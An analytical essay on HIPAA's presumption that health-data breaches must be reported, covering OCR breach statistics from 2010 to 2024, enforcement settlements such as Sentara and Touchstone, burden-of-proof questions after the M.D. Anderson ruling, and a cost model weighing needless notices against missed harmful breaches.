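Companies reported about three times as many small health data breaches in 2018 as in 2012, the last full year before HIPAA's presumption took effect. Reports of large breaches grew much less over the same period, and their later growth came from hacking. This fits the idea that the presumption led companies to report more minor incidents, but other changes could explain part of the increase.

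The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), the part of HHS that enforces HIPAA, counts breaches affecting 500 or more people separately from smaller ones. Most figures in the table come from OCR's *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, the latest edition of which covers 2024. Others come from summaries of those reports: for 2011 and 2012, Davis Wright Tremaine's *New HIPAA Reports to Congress Shed Light on OCR Enforcement* (2014) and Bricker's *Federal Government Report on Data Breaches in Health Care*; for 2018, Thomson Reuters' *HHS Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Breach Notifications*; and for 2022, ArentFox Schiff's *Key Takeaways from OCR's CY22 HIPAA Reports to Congress*.

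| Year | Rule | Large breaches (500 or more people) | People affected by large breaches | Small breaches (under 500 people) | People affected by small breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Harm test | 207 | 5.4 million | Over 25,000 | Over 50,000 |
| 2011 | Harm test | 236 | Over 11 million | 25,705 | 151,605 |
| 2012 | Harm test | 222 | About 3 million | 21,194 | 165,135 |
| 2018 | Presumption | 302 | Over 12 million | 63,098 | Nearly 297,000 |
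| 2019 | Presumption | 408 | – | 62,771 | – |
| 2020 | Presumption | 656 | – | 66,509 | – |
| 2021 | Presumption | 609 | 37.2 million | 63,571 | 319,215 |
| 2022 | Presumption | 626 | – | 63,966 | 257,105 |
| 2023 | Presumption | 732 | 113.2 million | 68,315 | 269,290 |
| 2024 | Presumption | 663 | 242.9 million | 74,299 | 340,618 |

The dashes are there because OCR's multi-year summaries count reports but not people.

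OCR assigns each breach in these reports to the year it happened or ended. Totals drawn from its public website, the "Wall of Shame", differ because people usually count the entries by report date. For 2024, Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare data breaches down in ’24* (2025) gave a total of 725 large breaches, and OCR later said it had received 742 reports that year, some about breaches from earlier years.

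### Small breaches rose first, large ones later

From 2010 to 2012, companies reported an average of about 24,000 small breaches a year. The number was more than two and a half times as high in 2018, but rose only another 18% by 2024. Large breaches, by contrast, were 36% above their 2010–2012 average in 2018 and then more than doubled by 2024.

The table skips 2013 to 2017, so it cannot show whether reports of small breaches jumped as soon as the presumption took effect or climbed gradually. For large breaches, other counts cover all of those years except 2014 and show a gradual rise. OCR opens a review of every large breach that companies report, and it opened 257 in 2013, according to HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule* compliance. The trade news site HIPAA Journal counted 270 large breaches on OCR's website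 for 2015, 327 for 2016 and 342 for 2017.

Nearly all the growth in reports of small breaches between 2011 and 2024 came from unauthorized access or disclosure, which includes letters mailed to the wrong patient and employees looking up a relative's records. Companies gave this as the cause of 84% of small breaches in 2011, as Davis Wright Tremaine noted. Reports in this category rose from about 21,600 that year to 69,773 in 2024. All other causes together, including theft, loss and hacking, accounted for about 4,100 reports in 2011, 5,500 in 2012 and 4,500 in 2024.

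Nearly all the growth was therefore in the category where a change of test should matter most. A clinic that mails a patient's appointment details to a stranger usually knows what it sent and where it went, and has to judge whether the disclosure matters. Under the harm test, the clinic could more easily decide not to notify the patient.

Most of these reports involve paper records, so hacking cannot explain this growth. Small breaches of paper records rose from about 15,900 in 2011 to 44,304 in 2024, even though hospitals were moving to electronic records.

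The added reports may also have concerned smaller mistakes. The totals in Bricker's *HHS sends two new HIPAA reports for 2011-2012 to Congress* give an average of 7.8 people affected per small breach in 2012, and by 2018 the average was 4.7. This is weak evidence, because the average was about two in 2010, when the harm test still applied.

Hacking has replaced theft as the main cause of large breaches. According to the HHS Office for Civil Rights, theft caused 99 of the 207 large breaches in 2010, while 12 involved hacking. In 2024, hacking caused 534 of 663, and theft caused 16. Excluding hacking, the number of large breaches fell from 195 to 129. Better encryption may account for some of that fall, since a company need not report the theft of a properly encrypted laptop. About half of the reports of large breaches involving stolen or lost electronic data in 2009 and 2010 mentioned that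 the company was introducing encryption.

These counts fit both predictions that lawyers made in 2013. Inside Privacy expected many more notices, and reports of small breaches did increase sharply. Kirk Nahra thought the new test would probably have little effect, and the counts of large breaches show no clear effect.

The presumption could still have affected reports of hacking. A hospital hit by ransomware may know that intruders got into its servers but not whether they copied any files. Under the harm test, it could more easily argue that it did not have to notify anyone than it could under the presumption. OCR categorizes breaches by how they happened, not by whether the organization established that anyone took the data, so the published totals do not show how many reports involve this uncertainty.

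### What else changed

The presumption took effect on September 23, 2013, the same day that the contractors HIPAA calls business associates became directly liable for many violations, which makes the effects of the two changes harder to separate. Contractors filed only 1,500 of the 74,299 reports of small breaches in 2024, so their reports explain little of the rise. Their full effect may be larger, since a hospital can report a breach at its contractor.

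In August 2016, HHS Office for Civil Rights (2016) announced that its regional offices would investigate more small breaches. In a presentation the following month, HHS Office for Civil Rights (2016) added that the offices could consider a lack of small-breach reports when comparing similar organizations. A hospital that had reported few mistakes would have had a reason to report more, regardless of the rule's presumption. This change also falls between 2012 and 2018, so it competes with the presumption as an explanation.

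People may have become more aware of health privacy. Complaints to OCR rose by about 24% in 2013, to 12,974, although the presumption applied for only the last three months of that year. Electronic records can also make it easier to find employees who open files without a good reason. In 2024, companies reported 15,209 small breaches involving electronic medical records.

Hacking grew so much after 2013 that it obscures any effect the presumption had on large breaches. GAO's *Electronic Health Information* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, found that reports of hacking and similar incidents increased by 843% from 2015 to 2021. The presumption was in force throughout those years, so its introduction cannot explain the increase. An OCR official told GAO that companies reported 36 ransomware attacks in 2016 and 199 in 2020. The official linked the overall rise in breaches to growing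 computer crime and thought many organizations' failure to analyze their security risks properly may also have contributed.

The number of people affected is an even worse measure of the rule's effect, because it depends on a few enormous breaches. National Law Review describes how a contractor for TRICARE, the US military's health program, lost backup tapes with data on about 4.9 million people. That loss accounts for about a third of everyone affected by large breaches in 2011 and 2012. *Analysis of 2017 Health Data Breaches* (Gross, 2018), a post on a security vendor's blog, gives a total of 113.3 million people for 2015. The attack on one insurer, Anthem, affected about 79 million of them. In 2017 the total was about 4.9 million, although companies reported more breaches than in 2015.

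In 2024, a ransomware attack on the payment processor Change Healthcare affected about 192 million people, or 79% of the total for all breaches that year. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) attributes more than half of the breached records in its data to this attack, the Anthem breach and a group of 2023 breaches at contractors. Some people appear in the totals more than once because several breaches exposed their data.

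A comparison with Australia suggests that the level of the harm threshold may matter as much as whether breaches are presumed reportable. Australian health providers sent 225 breach notifications in 2025 under a rule that requires reporting only when a breach meets a harm threshold. US health care providers reported about 69,000 breaches in 2024, roughly 25 times as many per person. But in 2011, when HHS still used its harm test, US providers already reported about eight times as many small breaches per person as Australian providers reported of all sizes in 2025. Australia's harm threshold is higher than the one HHS used then. The comparison is rough, partly because Australia's scheme does not cover hospitals run by state governments.

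### More reports, but few investigations

Small breaches made up about 99% of reports under both rules. Fox Rothschild's *A Peek Behind the OCR Wall of Shame* (2012) gives totals of 435 large breaches and more than 57,000 small ones from September 2009 to May 2012. In 2024, small breaches again made up 99% of reports but accounted for only 0.14% of the people affected.

Many of the small breaches affect very few people. HIPAA Journal's *OIG Publishes 2016 Medicaid Data Breach Report* describes an HHS inspector general study of 1,260 breaches that state Medicaid agencies and their contractors reported. Almost two-thirds affected one person, and only 1% affected 500 or more.

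Even under the harm test, HHS received far more breach reports than it expected. In 2009 it forecast 106 reports a year, including 50 for small breaches, according to an article posted to the BreachExchange mailing list. For 2010 it received more than 25,000 reports of small breaches, about 500 times the 50 it had forecast. The forecast relied on a public database of data losses, which probably didn't include incidents such as a test result faxed to the wrong office.

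The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) investigates very few small breaches. It opened investigations into all 663 large breaches from 2024 but only two small ones. It reports opening nine investigations into small breaches from 2023 and two into those from 2022. About one in 37,000 small breaches from 2024 led to an investigation, eight years after OCR said it would look into more of them.

Reports of small breaches may still be useful without an investigation. OCR can look for organizations that repeatedly make the same mistake, and its regional offices may consider such patterns when choosing cases. Companies also told OCR that they had retrained staff and corrected software that matched patients with the wrong addresses. But companies reported the same kinds of fixes in 2010, so these accounts do not show that the presumption led to more fixes. The statistics support the claim that regulators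 now receive more reports, but give little evidence that regulators learn more from the additional ones.

Not every report describes a breach under the law. In its report for 2009 and 2010, OCR counted an incident whenever a company chose to notify, even if one of HIPAA's exceptions may have applied. If the presumption made companies more cautious, some of the increase may be reports that the law did not require.

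### How long reports take

The statistics do not show whether the presumption made companies report sooner. OCR's annual totals group breaches by the year they happened, not by how long companies took to discover or report them. The 60-day limit for notifying patients was also the same under both rules.

OCR can learn of a small breach much later than the patient does. If a clinic discovered a misdirected letter on January 2, 2024, it had to write to the patient within 60 days but did not have to tell OCR until March 1, 2025, almost 14 months later. A regulator that relied on these reports to spot new kinds of failure could learn of one more than a year late.

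The best evidence on compliance with the deadlines comes from the HHS Office for Civil Rights' 2016 and 2017 audits of 166 health care providers, insurers and other organizations covered by HIPAA, along with 41 of their contractors. The agency's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* concluded that most of the organizations other than contractors sent their breach notices on time. These figures include no comparable audit result from before the presumption, so they cannot show whether compliance improved.

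Some companies report a large breach before they know how large it is. HIPAA Journal noticed that many entries on OCR's website listed 500 or 501 people affected, and suspected that these numbers were placeholders. Its early total for 2024 was about 185 million people, less than the 192 million that OCR later gave for the Change Healthcare attack alone. A deadline can therefore get companies to report while they are still investigating, but their first reports may greatly understate the damage.

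### Decisions that leave no public record

OCR's statistics leave out every incident for which a company rebutted the presumption, so nobody can use them to calculate how often companies rebut it or how often they are wrong to do so.

This gap also limits the comparison between the two rules. The number of reports depends on how many impermissible uses or disclosures companies find and what share of them they decide need no report. Reports of small breaches rose from about 24,000 a year to about 63,000. If companies found 100,000 incidents a year throughout, the share they left unreported must have fallen from 76% to 37%, and the presumption or stricter enforcement would have had a large effect. But if they always left half unreported, the number of incidents they found must have risen from 48,000 to 126,000, and the presumption might have had no effect. The totals fit either explanation,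 although the growth in misdirected letters and similar mistakes makes a fall in the unreported share somewhat more plausible.

Even knowing how often organizations dismiss incidents as low-risk would not show how often they are wrong. A hospital might dismiss 100 incidents and be right about 99 of them, or about 60. If it wrongly decides that a stranger destroyed a patient's records, and the patient later has her identity stolen, she may never learn where the thief got her details. Researchers cited in OPEN MINDS's *6,468 Personal Health Information Data Breaches Reported To Feds* think OCR's count of large breaches from October 2009 to October 2024 is too low, partly because companies underreport. They do not separate honest mistakes in risk assessments from deliberate concealment or breaches that nobody noticed.

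OCR could estimate both rates by taking a random sample of organizations, requesting every assessment in which they decided not to notify, and having its own staff judge those incidents again. HIPAA already requires organizations to keep these assessments. The audit finding about prompt notices does not provide these rates, because it covers only the notices that organizations sent.

Comparing similar organizations is an easier check. If one hospital reports 60 small breaches a year and another of the same size reports none, the second may be unusually careful, may have failed to notice its mistakes, or may have decided that none of them needed a report. The difference gives OCR a reason to ask for the second hospital's risk assessments, but it is not evidence that any of them are wrong.

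Companies that sell software for assessing incidents could also count how many incidents their customers enter and how many of those they report. These counts would include incidents that never reach OCR, but only at organizations that care enough about compliance to buy the software. A vendor would also benefit from results suggesting that its product saves customers from sending unnecessary notices.

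Researchers could also use California's health facility reports to check whether hospitals were right to call incidents low-risk. The state once required these facilities to report unauthorized access to patient information without a risk test comparable to HIPAA's, so a hospital might have had to tell the state about a misdirected fax that it could lawfully leave out of its reports to OCR. If it sent the state 50 reports in a year and OCR 35 about the same kinds of incident, it probably judged about 15 to be low-risk under HIPAA. Researchers would have to match the incidents one by one, since the two laws define a breach differently, but they could then read the state's reports on those 15 and assess the hospital's decisions. The result would not cover insurers or incidents that the hospital reported to neither agency.

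## How regulators have enforced HIPAA's presumption

OCR rarely makes a company pay for failing to report a breach, and even more rarely for misjudging whether it had one. HHS's public list of HIPAA settlements and penalties, *Resolution Agreements*, had about 150 entries from July 2008 to August 2025, and only two headlines mention a notification failure. Presence Health told patients too late about missing paper records, and Sentara Hospitals decided that most of a misdirected mailing was not a breach. Some other settlements, including at least four that OCR announced in 2026, include a notification failure among several violations.

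### How an unreported breach comes to light

A company that decides not to notify keeps its assessment in its own files, so OCR usually depends on someone else to report the incident. In Sentara's case, that was a person who found another patient's information in a hospital bill.

According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with Touchstone Medical Imaging, a chain of diagnostic imaging centers, OCR received an email in May 2014 alleging that patients' Social Security numbers were visible online. Three days later, OCR confirmed through a Google search that anyone could see patients' records.

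Criminals sometimes reveal a breach by publishing what they took. In December 2020 an intruder got into the systems of MMG Fusion, which sells software to dental practices, and patients' data later appeared on the dark web. OCR began investigating in March 2023, after someone complained about the posted data and the unreported incident (HHS, 2026).

Regulators investigating one breach can also find problems with others. After Presence was late in reporting missing records, OCR looked at its smaller breaches from 2015 and 2016 and found more late notices, according to Bricker's *OCR Settlement a Message to Providers*.

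Journalists can help too, but they miss a lot. In *First HIPAA enforcement action for lack of timely breach notification settles*, a post on a website that tracks data breaches, Dissent (2017) admitted never having covered the Presence breach, although it had been on OCR's "Wall of Shame" since 2014.

All these routes work best for breaches that leave visible signs. A stranger who receives the wrong bill can complain, but a health insurer's customers cannot see that an AI assistant opened their files. If a thief has the files and uses them quietly, OCR may never hear of the incident. The bad decisions OCR finds are therefore probably not typical of those it misses.

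Once OCR investigates, the company has to cooperate and may have to produce its assessment of the incident. An adviser named Dunlap says in *Ongoing noncompliance leads to serious settlement for small clinic* that OCR almost always requests a company's risk analysis and its plan for reducing the risks, even if the incident had nothing to do with security. The risk analysis, which the Security Rule requires, is a general study of threats to the company's electronic data and is separate from the four-factor assessment of a single incident. A company that reports a breach may therefore be penalized for poor security, even if it handled the notice perfectly.

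### Sentara's eight patients

Sentara runs hospitals in Virginia and North Carolina. According to HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with Sentara, the company merged 577 patients' billing statements with 16,342 other people's mailing labels. The statements gave patients' names, account numbers and dates of service. After a risk assessment, Sentara reported a breach affecting eight people.

Sentara Hospitals left 569 of the affected people out of its breach report because it believed that a disclosure without a diagnosis or other medical details was not a reportable breach. OCR advised Sentara to report them too (Grady, 2019, *Health system's refusal to properly report breach to OCR*), but it still refused (Health Data Management, *Sentara Hospitals reaches $2.175M HIPAA settlement with OCR*).

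Sentara's reasoning would have been easier to defend before 2013, because the old harm test might have excused a disclosure that revealed only a patient's name and hospital visit. Under the presumption, the lack of a diagnosis helps the company on only one of four factors. Sentara would also have had to consider who received the bills, whether they read them, and whether it had got the bills back. It might have shown a low probability of compromise for some patients, such as any whose bills came back unopened, but not for all 569 just because their bills contained no diagnosis.

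Sentara paid $2,175,000, or about $3,800 for each patient it left out. The settlement also covered its failure to sign a required contract with its parent company, which handled patient data for it. JD Supra, a legal news site, found the amount surprisingly high for what Sentara called a single billing "error". It also noted that OCR's director, Roger Severino, used unusually strong language in accusing the hospitals of refusing to comply even after a warning.

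That refusal probably explains much of the amount paid. A hospital that made the same mistake but corrected it when OCR objected might have paid nothing, so the case is weak evidence of how OCR treats an honest misjudgment. Such misjudgments may be common, since the law firm Foley says organizations frequently struggle to decide whether a disclosure meets the "low probability" standard.

For two years, the settlement required Sentara to send HHS a description of each incident it decided was not a breach, along with any risk assessment, within 15 days of the decision. If OCR disagreed, Sentara had to revise the assessment and notify the patients. OCR could therefore check these decisions while warning patients might still help, much as Florida can check a company's finding that a breach was harmless.

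### Late notices and missing ones

In most of the other cases, companies notified late or not at all. Besides the agreements above, the table uses HHS's agreement with OSF HealthCare, an Illinois-based hospital system, and its April 2026 announcement about Assured Imaging, a medical screening company. *Ransomware Fallout* (Fisher, 2026) describes the settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network in Pennsylvania, and Teiss' *Lehigh Valley Health Network to pay $65 million in landmark ransomware settlement* gives the number of people affected. The figure for Presence comes from the OCR press release that Dissent reprinted.

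| Company and year of announcement | People affected | Notification failure | What the company said or did | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence Health, 2017 | 836 | Notices 101 to 106 days after discovery | Blamed miscommunication among staff | $475,000 |
| Touchstone, 2019 | 307,839 | Notice after 147 days | At first claimed that no patient data was exposed | $3,000,000 |
| Sentara, 2019 | 577 | No report to HHS for 569 of them | Held that data without diagnoses did not count | $2,175,000 |
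| MMG Fusion, 2026 | About 15 million | Did not notify the dental practices it served | No explanation in the agreement | $10,000 |
| Assured Imaging, 2026 | 244,813 | Late notice to patients | No explanation in the announcement | $375,000 |
| OSF HealthCare, 2026 | 53,907 | Notice after 161 days | Took 123 days to establish that attackers had stolen data | $552,250 |
| Lehigh Valley, 2026 | About 134,000 | Report after about three months | Admitted that attackers had stolen data and posted it | $800,000 |

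Only the Presence settlement was solely about notification. The other companies also settled allegations such as poor security or missing contracts, so their payments don't measure the penalty for late notice alone. Presence lost paper schedules for its operating rooms and discovered the loss about a month after the presumption took effect. The law firm McDonald Hopkins notes that each late day counted as a separate violation under the agreement, so potential penalties can grow quickly even when a breach affects fewer than a thousand people.

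Touchstone nearly escaped its duty by denying there was anything to report. The FBI warned it about the open server the same day OCR received the email. AuntMinnie's *Tenn. imaging group hit with $3M fine for data breach* (2019) reports that the company at first claimed no patient information had been exposed, and admitted otherwise only during OCR's investigation. The claim was unusually easy to check because OCR had already seen the records through Google. OCR would have had much more trouble disproving a similar claim about a private server with missing logs.

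OSF's case is the best example of OCR applying the rule to an unresolved incident. On April 23, 2021, OSF found a ransom note and ransomware-infected files. It confirmed only on August 24 that the attackers had stolen patients' data, and it notified the patients and HHS on October 1. If the 60 days had started when OSF confirmed the theft, it would have had 22 days to spare. OCR found the notices late, probably because it counted from the day OSF discovered the ransomware. Although OSF admitted no violation, other hospitals can learn from its case that if they still cannot tell after two months whether anyone took the data, they should either notify or have enough evidence to rebut the presumption.

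MMG's case shows how little a company may pay for not reporting a breach. MMG paid $10,000, which was less than a tenth of a cent per person. OCR took the company's finances into account, and a larger penalty might have left less money for notifying people and fixing the security problems. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* with MMG, signed in June 2025, required the company to write a breach risk assessment and revise it until HHS approved it. MMG then had to tell its clients, as far as possible, which patients were affected. The intrusion was four and a half years old when the agreement was signed, and some patients had probably moved or changed dentists by then.

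### How often a breach leads to a payment

HHS's list includes 14 settlements and penalties from 2024. At least three concerned patients' access to their own records, so at most 11 could have arisen from breaches. Eleven payments would be roughly one for every 60 large breaches that companies reported from that year, or one for every 6,800 breaches of any size. These ratios are only a guide to scale, because the payments in any year mostly concern breaches from earlier years.

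Enforcement has since slowed. Fisher (2026), in *Record Access Remains an Issue*, described a significant drop in announced settlements over the previous year and a half. By late April 2026, OCR had collected $1,278,000 from six investigations that year (NetSec.news, *OCR Imposes $1,165,000 in HIPAA Penalties on Four Covered Entities*, 2026), less than Sentara alone paid in 2019.

Notification failures are nevertheless appearing more often in the remaining settlements. Fisher says that OCR has not often faulted organizations for late notice, and that Lehigh Valley's delay was far shorter than some. OCR may be taking deadlines more seriously, or it may be adding an easy charge to cases it would have brought anyway. All four 2026 cases followed hacking, and none involved OCR disputing a company's written conclusion that the data was probably safe.

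The cases also take years. Assured Imaging reported its ransomware attack in May 2020, and OCR announced the settlement in April 2026, near the end of the six years that HHS normally has to impose a penalty after a violation. A company that conceals a breach for several years therefore leaves OCR little time to investigate, though OCR could argue that each further day without notice is a new violation.

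Counting payments understates OCR's influence, because a company can often end an investigation by correcting the problem. HHS says it may impose a penalty if it cannot resolve the matter satisfactorily through such informal means. If a hospital sends overdue notification letters after a call from OCR, enforcement has changed its behavior, even if no payment is recorded.

### Who has to prove what when OCR seeks a penalty

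HHS must still prove other violations despite the presumption. In 2018 an administrative judge upheld penalties of $4.3 million against M.D. Anderson, a cancer center in Texas. A thief had taken an unencrypted laptop from an employee's home, and two other people had lost unencrypted USB drives. The devices held data on more than 33,000 patients. M.D. Anderson had reported the losses, so the dispute was about encryption and disclosure.

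The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the penalties in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021). HIPAA defines a disclosure as releasing information, or giving access to it, outside the organization that holds it. The court read this to require both an act by the organization and an outside recipient. HHS had shown that M.D. Anderson lost control of the data, but not that anyone outside had received it.

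The court also based its decision on the encryption rule, which it said required a mechanism for encrypting data. M.D. Anderson had one, even though some staff had not used it. The court faulted HHS for treating similar organizations differently and for misreading the limits on penalties. During the appeal, the government had conceded that it could not defend a penalty of more than $450,000.

If HHS seeks a penalty for a missing notice, HIPAA's hearing rules require the company to prove that it complied with the breach notification rule. HHS has to prove most other violations, including impermissible disclosures.

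The missing logs would therefore make it easier for OCR to penalize the health insurer for not telling customers about the 2,000 files than for disclosing them. To penalize the insurer for not telling customers, OCR would first have to establish an impermissible use, and the logs of the assistant opening the files would help. The insurer would then have to prove a low probability of compromise, which it could not do without the missing logs. To penalize it for disclosing the files, OCR would have to show, at least under the Fifth Circuit's reading, that they had reached someone outside, and the charge would fail because the logs needed to show this are missing.

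This division also protects a company that notifies because it cannot rule out a theft, since HHS would still have to prove that an impermissible disclosure occurred.

But the Fifth Circuit's reading could also weaken the presumption, which applies only after an impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure. If a doctor leaves an unencrypted drive on a train, a company could argue that losing it was not a disclosure and that nobody has shown that a stranger opened it. HHS would probably reply that the presumption is meant for such losses. The company's argument is harder to make after a hack, because an intruder who reaches the data has accessed or acquired it whether or not the company "disclosed" anything.

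Companies seldom test these points in court. In its agreement with OSF, OCR still treated ransomware attackers' theft of data as an impermissible disclosure by the hospital system. The Fifth Circuit's decision does not bind courts in Illinois, and OSF gave up its right to a hearing when it settled. Settlements save both sides time and money, but they leave other companies without a ruling on what a company must show to rebut the presumption.

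### Whether the written assessment is enough

If penalties are this rare, the presumption might be a formality for a company that wants to keep quiet.

Lawsuits increase the temptation to stay silent. Lehigh Valley paid OCR $800,000 but settled a class action for $65 million, after attackers posted clinical photographs of patients online. Suppose a notice would lead to lawsuits costing a company $5 million, and silence, if discovered, would lead to the same lawsuits plus a $2.175 million penalty like Sentara's. Staying silent would be cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery was above about 70% (5 ÷ 7.175). This estimate leaves out effects on the company's reputation and any extra damages for concealment. OCR's penalties would have to be several times larger to change the result much.

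The volume of reports is the best evidence on the other side. Companies report tens of thousands of small breaches a year although OCR investigates almost none of them, so the risk of a fine can hardly be their reason. Privacy officers may just be following the rule, and having to record reasons on all four factors makes it harder to dismiss an incident casually. An employee who disagrees with the assessment can also complain to OCR, which could then compare the document with the facts. However, companies already reported about a third as many breaches under the harm test, so the written assessment cannot explain all of the reporting.

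Sentara had a written assessment and still excluded nearly 99% of the patients. The assessment did not prevent the mistake, but it stated a specific reason that OCR could reject. JD Supra counted the case among OCR's fastest, at about two and a half years from complaint to settlement. A written assessment therefore seems more useful as evidence after a complaint than as a restraint on a company that expects none.

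The presumption probably works well for misdirected letters and similar mistakes, where notifying one patient costs little and the recipient may complain anyway. It works less well where notice would be expensive and outsiders are unlikely to discover the breach. Both are true of the insurer's incident, because its customers saw nothing and a letter to 2,000 of them could lead to a lawsuit.

HHS may already have some evidence on how reliable companies' assessments are. For two years from November 2019, Sentara had to send HHS every decision that an incident was not a breach, so HHS could count how often its staff disagreed with those decisions. Sentara knew HHS was watching, so its error rate was probably lower than that of a hospital whose assessments no regulator reads.

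## The cost of reports about harmless incidents

A presumption rule brings in reports of harmful incidents that nobody can prove were harmful, but it also makes companies report many harmless ones. The company has to write each needless report and the regulator has to read it. Customers who get a letter about a harmless incident may worry needlessly or stop reading such letters.

### A model with 1,000 incidents

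Suppose companies find 1,000 incidents in a year, and 50 of them did harm. Investigators can establish what happened in 60% of both the harmful and the harmless incidents, so they prove harm in 30 cases and rule it out in 570. Of the 400 unresolved incidents, 20 did harm and 380 did not.

If a harm-first rule requires proof of harm, companies report 30 harmful incidents and leave another 20 harmful ones unreported. Under a presumption rule, they report the same 30 and all 400 unresolved incidents. The regulator then learns of every harmful incident, but 380 of the 430 reports are about harmless ones.

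The presumption therefore adds 19 needless reports for every extra harmful incident it reveals (380 ÷ 20). It is the better rule only if missing a harmful incident costs more than 19 times as much as a needless report. If a needless report costs $10,000 in staff time, postage and worry, a missed incident would have to cost more than $190,000 to justify the presumption.

The break-even ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the share of unresolved incidents that did harm, which is 5% here. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 18% of reported safety incidents did some harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If unresolved incidents had the same mix, the ratio would be about 4.6 for any harm and more than 99 for major harm. For the health insurer, where there is a 26% chance that someone suffers serious harm, the ratio is just under three.

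Australia requires a report if serious harm is more likely than not. By the same formula, this 50% cutoff minimizes total cost only if a missed incident costs as much as a needless notice. That may be reasonable, because likely harm to one person can meet the Australian test, while the notice may go to thousands. But if a missed incident costs 19 times as much as a needless notice, companies should report whenever the chance of harm is above 5%.

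### What better logs change

Now suppose companies keep better logs, and investigators can settle 90% of incidents instead of 60%.

| Incidents settled | Rule | Reports | Harmless incidents reported | Harmful incidents missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Harm-first | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 60% | Presumption | 430 | 380 | 0 |
| 90% | Harm-first | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| 90% | Presumption | 145 | 95 | 0 |

The break-even ratio is still 19, because the logs settle the same share of harmful and harmless incidents. But the choice of rule matters much less, because better logs eliminate three-quarters of the mistakes under either rule.

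Companies gain from keeping those logs only under the presumption. Suppose each report costs a company $50,000. Under the presumption, better logs reduce the number of reports by 285, which saves companies about $14 million. Under the harm-first rule, better logs add 15 reports, which cost companies $750,000 on top of the price of the logs. Companies that kept no logs and could not show whether any incident was harmful would report all 1,000 incidents under the presumption and none under the harm-first rule.

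Unless a law separately requires logs, a harm-first rule can therefore reward a company for knowing less about its own systems.

### What the model assumes

The 5% rate of harm is invented, as is the assumption that investigators settle harmful and harmless incidents equally often. It may be harder to prove that files stayed on a system than that they left it. If investigators settled 80% of the harmful incidents but 50% of the harmless ones, 10 harmful and 475 harmless incidents would remain unresolved, and the ratio of harmless to harmful would rise to 47.5. Skilled attackers may delete logs, which would make harmful incidents harder to settle. If investigators settled 40% of the harmful incidents and 60% of the harmless ones, the ratio would fall to about 12.7.

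The model also assumes that investigators never reach a wrong answer, that companies obey the law, and that the rule does not affect how many incidents companies notice. Real rules are less extreme than the two in the table. Australia's can require a report without proof of harm, and HIPAA's allows a rebuttal, so the real gap would be smaller than 400 reports.

The most doubtful assumption is that the cost and effect of each report don't depend on how many others there are. Under the harm-first rule, people affected by 30 harmful incidents get a warning, and under the presumption people affected by all 50 do. But if the extra letters made people 40% less likely to act on any of them, that advantage would disappear, because 60% of 50 is 30. With better logs, a 10% drop would be enough to erase it, because the presumption adds only five harmful incidents to the 45 that companies report anyway.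 However, 145 notices would tire people less than 430.

### What a breach notice does for the people who get it

A data breach letter can protect its reader only if the reader acts on it. In *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws*, Romanosky (2011) writes that the reader can check their credit history, close an account, take some other step, or do nothing. To test whether the letters worked, he and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared identity theft rates in US states with and without notice laws.

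The estimated effect of data breach notification laws on identity theft changed as the research went on. An early draft found no statistically significant effect, even after allowing for income, urbanization and the strictness of each law, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* A trade press headline presented this as proof that the laws don't work. The blog post *Please read more carefully* objected that failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none, and that the data might just be poor. Schneier (2009), in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reported a later estimate, based on data from 2002 to 2007, that the laws reduced identity theft by 2% on average.

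The published version of *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) attributes up to 35% of known identity thefts to corporate data breaches. If the whole 2% reduction in identity theft came from those thefts, the laws prevented about 6% of them.

The effect is small for any one recipient. iTnews puts a person's chance of identity theft after a breach at about 2%. If a notice reduced that risk by 6%, companies would have to send about 830 letters to prevent one theft. In the insurer's case, there is only a 30% chance that the customers' files left its systems, which raises the number to about 2,800, more than the 2,000 customers it would write to. This estimate is crude because it leaves out the harms that matter most when medical files leak, such as embarrassment or trouble with an employer, and because it attributes the laws' entire effect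 to the letters.

Some of that achievement probably came from companies. Schneier argues that notice laws make companies bear more of the cost of a breach, giving them a reason to spend more on prevention. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the fear of losing reputation and customers as the main way these laws are supposed to work, although it calls their effectiveness "far from settled". If they do work this way, a notice can be useful even when every recipient throws it away. But a needless notice then punishes a company whose data may never have left its systems, and reduces the advantage of having good security.

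None of these estimates isolates the effect of the additional notices that a presumption produces. They compare having a law with not having one, but the laws differ in whether companies must tell regulators, who can enforce them, and how likely harm must be before a notice is due. Kesari, in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, criticizes legal scholars for treating notice laws as if their only function were to inform consumers. An average effect of 2% could come from one kind of law that works well and another that does nothing.

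The direct case for notice fatigue therefore rests mostly on judgment, as it did when HHS decided not to require a notice after every mistake. Kirk Nahra, a lawyer Bloomberg BNA interviewed in 2013, credited the department with recognizing that notices without a purpose cause "unfounded concerns for individuals." The worry is plausible, and the 40% figure in the model shows how strong the effect would need to be to cancel the presumption's benefit. The effect would have to be very strong if logs were poor, but only slight if they were good.

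### When banks report too much

Regulators can tire of reports too, and banking has the longest record of this. Almost all countries require banks to report transactions that might be money laundering to the authorities. A bank may face a fine for failing to report one, but reporting an innocent customer usually costs it only the paperwork.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a formal model of how banks respond to fines for failing to report suspicious transactions. Banks monitor transactions and decide which to report, and the authorities use the reports to choose whom to investigate. As the fines rise, banks report transactions that look less and less suspicious. The authorities then have more reports, but each one is less useful for making that choice. In the later published version, Takáts concludes that more reports can mean less information overall, and finds the available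 evidence consistent with this.

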